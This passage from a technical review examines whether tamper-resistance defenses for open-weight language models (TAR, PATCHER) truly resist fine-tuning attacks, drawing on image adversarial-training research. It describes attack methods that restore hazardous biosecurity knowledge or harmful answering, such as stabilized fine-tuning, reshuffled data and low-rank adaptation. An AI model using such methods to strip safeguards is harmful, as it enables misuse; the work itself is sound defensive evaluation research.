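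Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that random starts help because they make the perturbations shorter. With the recommended step, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with random starts. Wong and colleagues had thought that random starts helped by showing the network perturbations from the whole box, since plain FGSM always moves to a corner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations into the corners too. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, almost the same as the 50.5% with ordinary PGD.

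Random starts only raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, though, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. Shorter perturbations are not the whole explanation, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues cite later work that avoided the collapse with larger ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a term to the training loss that rewards gradient alignment. This prevented the collapse even at large limits, but it required extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that requires less. They compare the gradient used to create the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. Training already does almost all the computation for both. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Their training method uses similar information to adjust the attack's step size.

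In Pan's remedy, the defender measures robust accuracy after every epoch, using ten-step PGD on 1,000 images kept out of training. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the defender resets the weights to their moving average. Pan combined this with a training method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights.

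The resets have to come early. When Pan raised the threshold from eight points to ten, one run reset an epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and ended at 7.9%. Resets also failed to rescue plain FGSM training. Its average survives the initial collapse but keeps drifting in the same direction as the weights, so it soon stops being robust too. In another collapsed run, robust accuracy stayed at 59% on the validation images but fell to 26% on test images under a longer attack, so a reset based on validation images would have missed the collapse.

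### What would count as the same failure in weights?

Catastrophic overfitting has four signs: the model resists the training attack, a stronger attack succeeds, the model loses its resistance suddenly, and masked gradients explain why the two attacks' results differ. Pan counts the loss as sudden if robust accuracy under ten-step PGD falls by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

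The first two signs alone are weak evidence of a collapse. Fine-tuning attacks are not confined to a perturbation ball of fixed size, so nearly any defense will withstand some attacks and fail against a long enough one. The sudden loss of robustness distinguishes a collapse from a defense that was never strong enough, and from robust overfitting, which is more gradual.

Masking also takes a different form in weights. In a masked image classifier, a weak attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist inside the ball. When a language model is masked, ordinary fine-tuning fails to reach nearby weights that would restore the hazardous knowledge, so an attacker can succeed by changing how the optimizer updates the weights, without using more data or steps.

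### Cross-entropy stopped only the first steps

A version of TAR that maximized the attacker's cross-entropy resisted only the first few steps of an attack. The attacker's loss exploded at those steps but stayed low afterward, and in the run that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted, the attacker recovered quickly. When TAR maximized entropy instead, the model eventually resisted at every step of the simulated attack.

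Cross-entropy can reward this. Suppose the defender averages the loss over 16 checkpoints of the attack. A cross-entropy of 100 at the first checkpoint and 2 at the other 15 gives an average of 8.1. The defender scores slightly better than with a steady 8 at all 16, although the attacker has recovered by the second checkpoint. Entropy, by contrast, can't exceed about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. One checkpoint at that maximum and the other 15 at 2 would average only 2.6, so the defender has to raise the later checkpoints as well.

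This can't be the full explanation for the plotted run, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in that run. How much a cap helps depends on its value.

The result resembles an FGSM collapse in that the model resists the first steps of an attack but not the later ones. But here the later steps are part of the training attack itself, so the failure was visible in the training curves, where Tamirisa and colleagues saw it. In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack keeps failing and the defender sees nothing wrong. The model also appears never to have resisted the later steps, so there was no resistance to lose. The cross-entropy run is therefore better explained by a badly chosen objective than by catastrophic overfitting, although Tamirisa and colleagues did not test whether the early explosion masked the gradients.

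### Exploding gradients in the finished model

The second candidate comes from the finished TAR model, trained with the entropy loss. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on hazardous biology text, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and the attacker's loss spiked. They suspected that these gradients changed the weights in large, unintended ways, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they stabilized the start of training, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly to near zero, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

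The stabilized attack was no longer than one of the original tests and used the same data, so its success is good evidence of masking. If the knowledge had been gone, or far away in weight space, a smoother start should not have made so much difference. Qi and colleagues' other retests also broke TAR, some just by repeating an attack with the data reordered.

The one-weight model from earlier shows how an attack can fail even when the weight starts close to the value that restores the knowledge. With step size s and curvature a, each attack step multiplies the distance to full recovery by (1 − sa). If sa is 0.1, the attacker gets closer at every step. If sa is 3, the multiplier is −2, so every step overshoots the target and doubles the distance. After ten steps, the weight is about 1,000 times as far away as at the start. If the defender has only raised the curvature, an attacker can still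 recover the knowledge by using a smaller step size.

Qi and colleagues did not directly test the link between large gradients and large weight changes. With Adam, a huge gradient does not by itself produce a huge step, but a step of ordinary size could still do damage if the loss is steep or sharply curved. Testing this would require measuring how far the weights move and how the loss changes along the way, with and without stabilization.

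*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust this kind of protection. It treats resistance to fine-tuning as a way of slowing the attacker's optimizer. Its own defense changes the spectrum of the weights, roughly how strongly each layer stretches its inputs in different directions, and provably slows training when the attacker doesn't adapt. But for a broad class of such defenses, including this one, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with only a linear increase in its size. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports another possible sign of masking, which is that gradient-free attacks can bring out harmful knowledge that safeguards against fine-tuning leave in a model.

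The table applies the four signs to both candidates.

| Sign | TAR with cross-entropy | Finished TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| Repels the training attack | No, only its first steps | Yes, at all 64 steps |
| A stronger attack succeeds | Yes, the rest of the same attack is enough | Yes, once stabilized |
| Resistance disappears suddenly | No sign that there was any at later steps | Never measured |
| Gradients are masked | Never measured | Probably, though the mechanism is only suspected |

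The finished TAR model matches catastrophic overfitting on three signs, one of them only probably, but the most distinctive sign is missing. Tamirisa and colleagues and Qi and colleagues report attacks on models whose training had ended, so their results don't show whether TAR relied on unstable gradients from the beginning, gradually came to rely on them, or lost more solid resistance during its 750 rounds of training.

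There is also evidence against a full collapse. A collapsed image classifier has almost no robustness to stronger attacks, but TAR withstood many 500-step attacks after training against attacks of only 64 steps. PGD training on images avoids the collapse if the attack has enough steps, according to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. If the same is true of weights, TAR's long simulated attack should make a collapse less likely than a short one would.

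It makes more sense to look for catastrophic overfitting in defenses that train against shorter or less varied attacks. *TamperBench* includes a version of TAR whose simulated attack takes one plain gradient step, which makes it the closest counterpart to FGSM training. PATCHER simulates a long attack but then adds the same weight change δ for 1,000 updates. Teymourian and colleagues blame this kind of repetition for epsilon overfitting. Here, the model could learn to refuse at weights θ and θ + δ but not in between. A defender could test for this without further training by asking harmful questions of models with weights θ + 0.25δ, θ + 0.5δ and so on.

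### A longer attack during training

Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and they stopped training if robust accuracy had suddenly dropped. To run the equivalent check for weights, a defender would pause training at intervals, fine-tune a copy of the model with a longer attack not used in training, record the copy's accuracy after the attack, and discard the copy. In a collapse, this accuracy would stay low for several checks and then jump, while the inner-loop loss hardly changed.

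The check would take little compute compared with TAR. A 500-step attack after every 50 rounds would add 7,500 attack steps to the 48,000 that TAR already runs, or about 16%. A second attack at each check would double the added steps.

Running two attacks would be worthwhile, because a longer attack alone may not be enough. Pan's three-step attack was longer than the training attack and still produced the wrong result. A long but unstable fine-tuning run could mislead a defender in the same way, so at least one of the attacks should have a stabilized start. The hazardous text should also be new to the model, because one of Pan's collapses did not show up on the validation images.

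Between checks, the defender could also monitor the attacker's gradient, which TAR's inner loop already computes at every step. The defender would compare the gradient's direction at the released weights with its direction a few steps later, on the same batch of text. This would be a rough counterpart to Teymourian and colleagues' warning sign. A sudden drop in similarity would suggest that the first gradient had become a poor guide to the rest of the attack.

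Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR, but they did this between training runs. During a run, they tracked the losses of the simulated attack. Neither they nor Qi and colleagues report testing against a longer held-out attack at intervals during training, or resetting the model to averaged weights.

TAR's outer loop already uses an optimizer that averages weights, ScheduleFree AdamW, and Fan and colleagues included weight averaging among the smoothing methods they tested for unlearning. But these experiments don't show whether the averaged weights would stay resistant while the current weights collapsed. Pan's resets work only if the average is still robust, and TAR starts from a safeguard that fine-tuning easily removes. A defender would therefore have to check that the averaged model withstands attacks before resetting to it.

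## Does resistance generalize beyond the attacks used in training?

A defender can catch catastrophic overfitting by running a stronger attack on the training images. This check misses robust overfitting, because robust accuracy on those images keeps rising, so the defender has to attack images the network has never trained on. With weights, there is only one model to attack, so what counts as a new test is less obvious. The attack can differ from those used in training by using new data, being of a different kind, or running longer. TAR's resistance carries over to some of these changes much better than to others.

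### Robust overfitting on images

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a ten-step PGD attack and pixel changes of up to 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on training images kept improving. The decline was not visible in clean accuracy on test images, which was 86.1% at the most robust checkpoint and 86.6% at the end.

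This was unexpected because ordinary networks rarely behave this way. Researchers usually train them for as long as possible, and test accuracy tends to keep improving even after a network fits its training data perfectly.

The same decline appeared on three other datasets. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Rice and colleagues continued training a robust network that other researchers had released.

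| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Best robust accuracy on test images | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Larger networks were more robust, but they showed the same gap between the best and the last checkpoint. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the curve and made the best checkpoint worse. FGSM training also overfitted in this way, and its robust accuracy fell from 46.3% to 40.2% even with a step small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

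Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping to prevent overfitting. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the checkpoint that scored best. On a smaller network, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test images themselves. They then tried five standard remedies for overfitting on the same network.

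| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masking a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labeled by an ordinary classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of the five did better at the end of training than early stopping alone. Only the extra images, when combined with early stopping, clearly did better than early stopping alone. The combination was necessary because robust accuracy fluctuated widely from one checkpoint to the next.

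Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a training method that balances clean and robust accuracy, was reported to reach 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found that this result came from an early checkpoint, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the attack used in the TRADES evaluation.

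### Why does robustness decline?

Researchers have proposed several causes of robust overfitting, some of which conflict. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found no robust overfitting with small perturbations and a lot with large ones. With large perturbations, removing training images that had low loss under attack eliminated robust overfitting, but removing those with high loss did not. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images becomes too weak to teach it anything useful, and fitting those images does harm.

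Another account attributes robust overfitting to the network memorizing high-loss images, some of which no longer match their labels after the attack. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) point out that the accounts conflict and suspect that robust overfitting has several causes.

In their own experiment, they studied how the attack changes during training. They saved checkpoints from a PGD training run and used each one to perturb the training and test images. They then trained a new network from scratch on each perturbed training set, with no further attacks, and measured its error on the matching test set. On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% to 23.9% over the period when robust overfitting set in. On handwritten digits, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low. The later perturbations were smaller but pointed in more varied directions, which may make it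 harder for a network to learn anything from them that applies to new images. This evidence is correlational, but the correlation persisted when the researchers strengthened or weakened robust overfitting by changing the penalty on large weights.

Later remedies partly follow from these explanations. Yu and colleagues raise the loss of low-loss images instead of removing them, so the training set doesn't shrink. Other methods smooth the network's weights or outputs, and adversarial weight perturbation flattens the loss around the weights. BETA's change to the attacker's goal also reduced the decline. Tian and Mao judge that the remedies available in 2023 improved robust accuracy on test images by only a few percentage points. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central problem that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

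### Robustness to one kind of perturbation

Robust overfitting concerns new images under a familiar attack, but networks can also fail on familiar images when the kind of perturbation is new. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares three limits on the attacker on CIFAR-10. It uses the L∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any pixel value, the L2 norm, and the L1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes and so allows large changes to a few pixels.

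| Perturbations used in training | Robust accuracy, L∞ | L2 | L1 | Against the worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, separate attacks | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, one combined attack | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training against L∞ changes gave good protection against L2 changes but little against L1 changes. Training on all three helped, especially when it used a combined attack. At each step, this attack finds the best move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

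Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why robustness to one type of perturbation can work against robustness to another. In their example, an input has one feature that usually indicates the label and many others that are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists an L∞ attacker, who can change every feature only slightly, but an L1 attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on that feature and flip it. A classifier that sums the weak features resists the L1 attacker, but an L∞ attacker can shift each feature slightly and reverse the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable limits on the perturbations, no classifier can do better than guessing on average over the two attacks.

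The trade-off was less extreme in their experiments on real image data, where covering several perturbation types usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each type alone. They also found that combining types can make an attack stronger. A slight rotation with faint noise did more damage than either at full strength, so a network that resists each type separately may still fail against a mixture.

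### What is a test set when there is only one model?

In adversarial training on images, every image gets its own perturbation, so 1,000 new images provide 1,000 new attacks. In tamper-resistance training, the model stays the same and the attack varies. A training image therefore corresponds to a simulated attack, with its own data, data order and optimizer, and a test set corresponds to a collection of attacks that the defender didn't train against. By training a second model with TAR, the defender would learn whether the method works again, but would learn little about the first model's safeguard.

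If each simulated attack counts as one training example, the training sets for tamper resistance are small compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. TAR's biosecurity training uses 750 simulated attacks drawn from six setups, so each setup comes up about 125 times. PATCHER trains against 15 weight changes.

TAR gives the simulated attacker 80% of the hazardous text and computes the defender's tamper-resistance loss on the other 20%. The defender trains on that 20% throughout the run, so that text can't also serve as a test set.

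### New data and new data orders

The mildest test repeats a training attack with the same text in a different order. The order matters because it determines which gradients the attacker follows and therefore the path the weights take. TAR's first tests did not meet this standard, because a fault in the data-loading software replaced the random seeds Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen with a default seed. The test attacks presented their text only in orders that had also occurred in training, which is roughly like testing an image classifier on its training images.

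The researchers found the fault after Qi and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps changed when they reshuffled the data. With the fault corrected, TAR still resisted for 500 steps in every data order tested, but results at 1,000 steps varied. TAR's success at 1,000 steps in the first tests had therefore depended partly on the familiar orders. The corrected accuracies are averages over three orders per attack.

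New text is a harder test, and TAR's evaluation includes little of it. Of the 26 biosecurity attacks, 20 used only the collection of hazardous text that the simulated attacks drew on, and just two used hazardous text the model had never seen. The chemical security and cybersecurity tests included no attacks with unseen hazardous text, because the researchers could not obtain a second collection of equal quality. An average over all the attacks is therefore a poor measure of resistance to new data.

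*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports a more direct comparison for refusals. PATCHER's simulated attacks use harmful answers from the BeaverTails collection. The researchers attacked the finished model with other BeaverTails examples and with examples from two other collections. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered fully, first with ordinary refusal training and then with PATCHER.

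| Source of the attacker's data | AdvBench requests | BeaverTails requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, as in training | 56.0, 18.2 | 38.8, 18.1 | 58.6, 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4, 37.1 | 29.8, 18.8 | 66.6, 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1, 71.4 | 25.2, 15.7 | 71.1, 57.3 |

PATCHER's advantage on AdvBench requests shrank from 38 points with familiar attack data to 5 points with Toxic-DPO, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. On BeaverTails requests, PATCHER still cut the attack success rate by more than a third whichever data the attacker used. The defender's refusal examples also came from BeaverTails, so these requests probably resemble those the model was trained to refuse. Generalization to new attack data is therefore a separate question from generalization to new requests, and an evaluation that draws both the attack data and the requests from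 the training collection will make a defense look stronger than it is.

PATCHER also protected better against attacks that used small datasets than against those that used large ones. The researchers suggest that a small dataset moves the weights along less varied paths, which the simulated attacks are more likely to have covered.

### New kinds of attacker

An early version of TAR failed against an attacker who fine-tuned in two phases, one on harmless text and one on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the attacks used in training and compared models trained with and without it.

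| | Accuracy after the two-phase attacks | Average over all 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase attack absent from training | 58.7% | 44.9% |
| Two-phase attack included | 29.7% | 35.2% |

The test attacks ran for 500 steps and arranged the phases differently from the training attack, so the model had learned to resist more than one exact procedure.

Adding two-phase attacks to training also improved resistance to other kinds of attack. Only two of the 26 test attacks had two phases, and without them the averages would still differ by about eight points (about 43.8% and 35.7%). This is more encouraging than Tramèr and Boneh's result, where covering several perturbation types made a network less robust to each one. However, it comes from a single comparison, and nobody has shown that each further kind of attack would help as much.

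It also affects how to read the 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the test attacks early in the project, but added others later because those had broken earlier versions of TAR. The later attacks guided the defense's design, so they belong in a validation set, which developers use to make choices, rather than a test set. The final score measures how well TAR withstands problems its developers already knew about.

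Every attack simulated during TAR's training changed all the weights directly, using one of two learning rates. The finished model resisted attacks less consistently when they used some other learning rates or low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the released weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that the attacker adds to them. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR is sensitive to which attacks it samples during training, and they expect that adding the missing kinds would fix these weaknesses.

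TAR's weakness against low-rank fine-tuning may be a more fundamental problem than the failure of L∞-trained defenses against L1 attacks. An L1 attacker can make changes that lie outside the L∞ ball used in training, so that failure isn't surprising. But full fine-tuning could in principle produce any weight change that low-rank fine-tuning produces. Unless the low-rank attacks simply moved the model further, TAR can't have made the whole region around the released weights safe. It seems to obstruct the paths that an ordinary optimizer takes through that region while leaving other paths open.

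A longer attack can also defeat a safeguard, even if its data and method are familiar.

### Does resistance to held-out attacks decline during training?

Robust overfitting, in Rice and colleagues' sense, means that resistance to held-out attacks improves at first and then gets worse while resistance to the training attacks keeps improving. A defense that does worse against held-out attacks than against training attacks hasn't necessarily overfitted in this sense, because the gap may have been there from the start. To check, a researcher would have to save checkpoints during the outer loop, run the same held-out attacks on each one, and plot post-attack accuracy against the number of outer-loop updates. Lower accuracy means more resistance, so in robust overfitting the curve would fall and then rise.

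The training curves published for TAR and PATCHER follow only the simulated attacks, so they do not show whether resistance generalizes beyond the attacks used in training. In PATCHER's curves, the loss on refusals rose more slowly in later attacks. Each attack used a fresh sample of harmful answers, so some resistance carried over to attacks the model had not yet trained against. But the samples all came from one collection, and the defender trained on the same refusals that the researchers used to measure the loss. For both methods, whether resistance to held-out attacks peaks and then declines is still an open question.

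The image results give reasons both to expect and to doubt that TAR will overfit to its training attacks. Yu and colleagues found that robust overfitting comes with strong training attacks and that extra images made it less severe, so TAR's combination of a long simulated attack and only six attack setups looks risky. On the other hand, TAR makes only 750 updates, compared with about 78,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. It also runs a new attack from the current weights each time, often on different text, while image training reuses the same images in every epoch.

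### Early stopping on held-out attacks

Early stopping would be worth trying for weights because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause of the decline. The defender would divide the available attacks into training, validation and test sets, keeping each kind of attack in a single set. If low-rank attacks appeared in all three, for example, the validation score would measure only how TAR handles new data, not how it handles a new kind of attacker. *TamperBench*, which runs nine tampering attacks, including fine-tuning in several languages, could supply some of the held-out attacks.

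At intervals during training, the defender would run every validation attack on fresh copies of the model, using several data orders, and record accuracy on the hazardous questions. The defender would compare checkpoints by the accuracy that the most successful attack reaches, since a real attacker needs only one that works. The defender would keep the checkpoint where this accuracy is lowest, among those that meet a minimum standard of general ability, because the procedure would otherwise favor a model that had lost that ability.

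These checks would take a lot of compute. Four validation attacks of 500 steps, each run with three data orders, take 6,000 steps per check. Checking every 50 rounds would add 90,000 steps to TAR's 48,000, and checking every 150 rounds would add 30,000. The defender could save some of these steps by running each attack with one data order first and repeating it with the other two only when a checkpoint looks like the best so far.

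A handful of attacks is also a much smaller sample than the 1,000 images that Rice and colleagues set aside. Some checkpoints will look good by luck, particularly if results vary with the data order, so the winning checkpoint's validation score will tend to be too favorable. The defender therefore needs the final collection and should use it only once.

Holding attacks back also has a drawback, because the defender can't train against them. Training TAR without the two-phase attack made it less resistant, with average post-attack accuracy almost ten points higher. A defender could use the held-out attacks to choose the number of training rounds, then train a new model for that many rounds against all the attacks, but would have no unfamiliar attacks left to test it with.

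## What did research on adversarial examples learn about testing defenses?

A defender learns little from a held-out attack if the attack is weak. Many researchers tested their defenses for image classifiers only against weak attacks, and others soon broke most of those defenses with stronger ones. These failures led to rules for testing defenses, six of which matter most for weights. Two apply unchanged, but the other four must be adapted because an attack on weights is a whole training run rather than a short search around one image.

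### How published defenses failed

Defensive distillation was an early case. Its designers proposed it as a general way to make neural networks robust, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced attacks that defeated it. Carlini and Wagner then evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

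Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that comes from the defense's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

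They found three causes of obfuscated gradients and a way around each:

- Some defenses include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker computes the network's output exactly but uses a smooth approximation of that step for the gradient.
- Some change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages over many random draws. The designers of one such defense had called an attack of this kind computationally impossible, but it reduced their classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.
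- Some process the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. The attacker searches only among images that this processing would leave unchanged.

One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their own tests, adversarial examples computed on a different network reduced accuracy further, to 67%. This was a sign that their main attack was too weak, since an attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to withstand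 a strong one.

The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either.

### Adaptive attacks become the norm

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a checklist. Its main requirement is to test a defense with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defense. They warned against following the list mechanically, since a useless defense could pass every item, while some of the strongest defenses fail at least one.

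The share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). But Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the recent defenses they examined from leading conferences, and found that most of them added no robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the 13 defenses without new techniques. Some designers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had chosen a loss that an attacker could maximize without changing the predicted label, the same problem that Robey and colleagues later identified in PGD training. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. But no single attack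 would have broken all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test can catch many weak defenses. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test designed to need no tuning by the user. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier attacks failed. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

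One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the network's scores z for the different classes:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only if a wrong class has the highest score. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but it leaves this ratio unchanged.

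Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that scores defenses with AutoAttack. It excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization loop on each input, because no standard test was reliable for these. The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved against each defense, so an adaptive attack can correct an AutoAttack score that is too high.

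RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for pixel changes of up to 8/255 shows why this column is needed. The top model, from 2024, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. MeanSparse, in second place, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone and therefore names MeanSparse as the most robust. The robust accuracy of a 2021 model built on differential equations fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when researchers added adversarial examples computed on a related model.

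The top score was 66.56% in 2021, and the entry for Mądry and colleagues' original method scores 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, the top score is 42.66%. Robust models are also still less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of identical architecture and found that the robust ones were 7.9 points less accurate on average.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's usual perturbations are unrealistically large, because even simple detectors can spot the altered images. This objection matters for a company that can filter inputs, but not for a developer who has published the weights.

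Researchers repeated the old mistakes when they began defending language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defenses against malicious prompts, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Tune the attack to the defense

Defenses for weights need to be tested with adaptive attacks, just as defenses for inputs do. An evaluator should find out how a safeguard works, ask what could make ordinary fine-tuning fail against it, and adjust the attack to overcome that. Qi and colleagues did this with TAR when they noticed its exploding gradients and stabilized the start of training.

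Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final measurement on test data. If the designers change the defense afterward, they need a new attack that takes the change into account. The attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR were adaptive only for those versions, not for the finished model.

Testing defenses against weight tampering takes more compute than testing defenses against adversarial inputs. Trying ten variants of a 500-step attack, each with five data orders, takes 25,000 training steps, about half as many as TAR's simulated attacks. This makes a shared collection of attacks attractive, and *TamperBench* is the closest counterpart to AutoAttack so far. Tramèr and colleagues' experience suggests that testing against such a collection should be treated as a minimum.

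### Compare with an undefended model

Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the protective parts of a defense and attacking what is left. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the attack. For comparison, RobustBench includes an ordinary classifier that is 94.78% accurate on clean inputs and 0% accurate under attack.

This rule also carries over unchanged, but a study of unlearning needs two comparison models. One is the original model, with its knowledge intact. Suppose it scores 70% on the hazardous questions, and the attack lowers this to 55% by training it on a narrow set of texts. A defended model that scores 50% after the same attack has lost most of its protection, because its score should be compared with 55%, not 70%. Zloczower and colleagues make this comparison possible by running each attack on both the defended model and its undefended counterpart.

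The other comparison model has an ordinary safeguard, such as RMU, without tamper-resistance training. If an attack can't restore the knowledge in that model, its failure against a tamper-resistant model isn't evidence that the tamper-resistance training worked.

### State the threat model

A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, nobody can design an experiment that could show a defense fails. Athalye and colleagues give as an example of a testable claim that a defense achieves 90% accuracy when an attacker with full access to the network can change each pixel by up to 0.031.

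All three parts change when the attack is on weights. The attacker wants a model that has the hazardous knowledge and still works, so an evaluation should also measure general ability after the attack. The attack is at best a partial success if the model gets the multiple-choice answers right again but can't write a coherent sentence.

Defenders of an image classifier may keep some things secret, such as random numbers generated for each input. Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it. A secret stored in published weights meets neither condition, because the attacker has a copy of the weights and the defender can't change that copy.

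The description of the attacker's capabilities needs the largest change. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on an attacker's computing power, so they do not count a defense as more robust just because it takes ten times as long to break. This is reasonable for images, where ε already limits how much the attacker can change the input. Open weights have no such limit, and a defense that makes an attack take ten times as much computation may have done what its designers intended. A claim of robustness therefore has to state how much computation and data the attacker can use. A testable version might read: "After fine-tuning for up to 2,000 steps on up to 10 million words, with any optimizer and data order, accuracy on the biosecurity questions stays below 35%."

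A defense should also be tested against an attacker with a realistic compute budget. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can rely on the computation needed to break it, as cryptography does, but they reject one that fails after a day of attack on a cluster of GPUs. Qi and colleagues add that a threat model for attacks on weights should name the methods the attacker may use, because a defense may withstand full fine-tuning and fail against low-rank fine-tuning.

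### Raise the budget until success levels off

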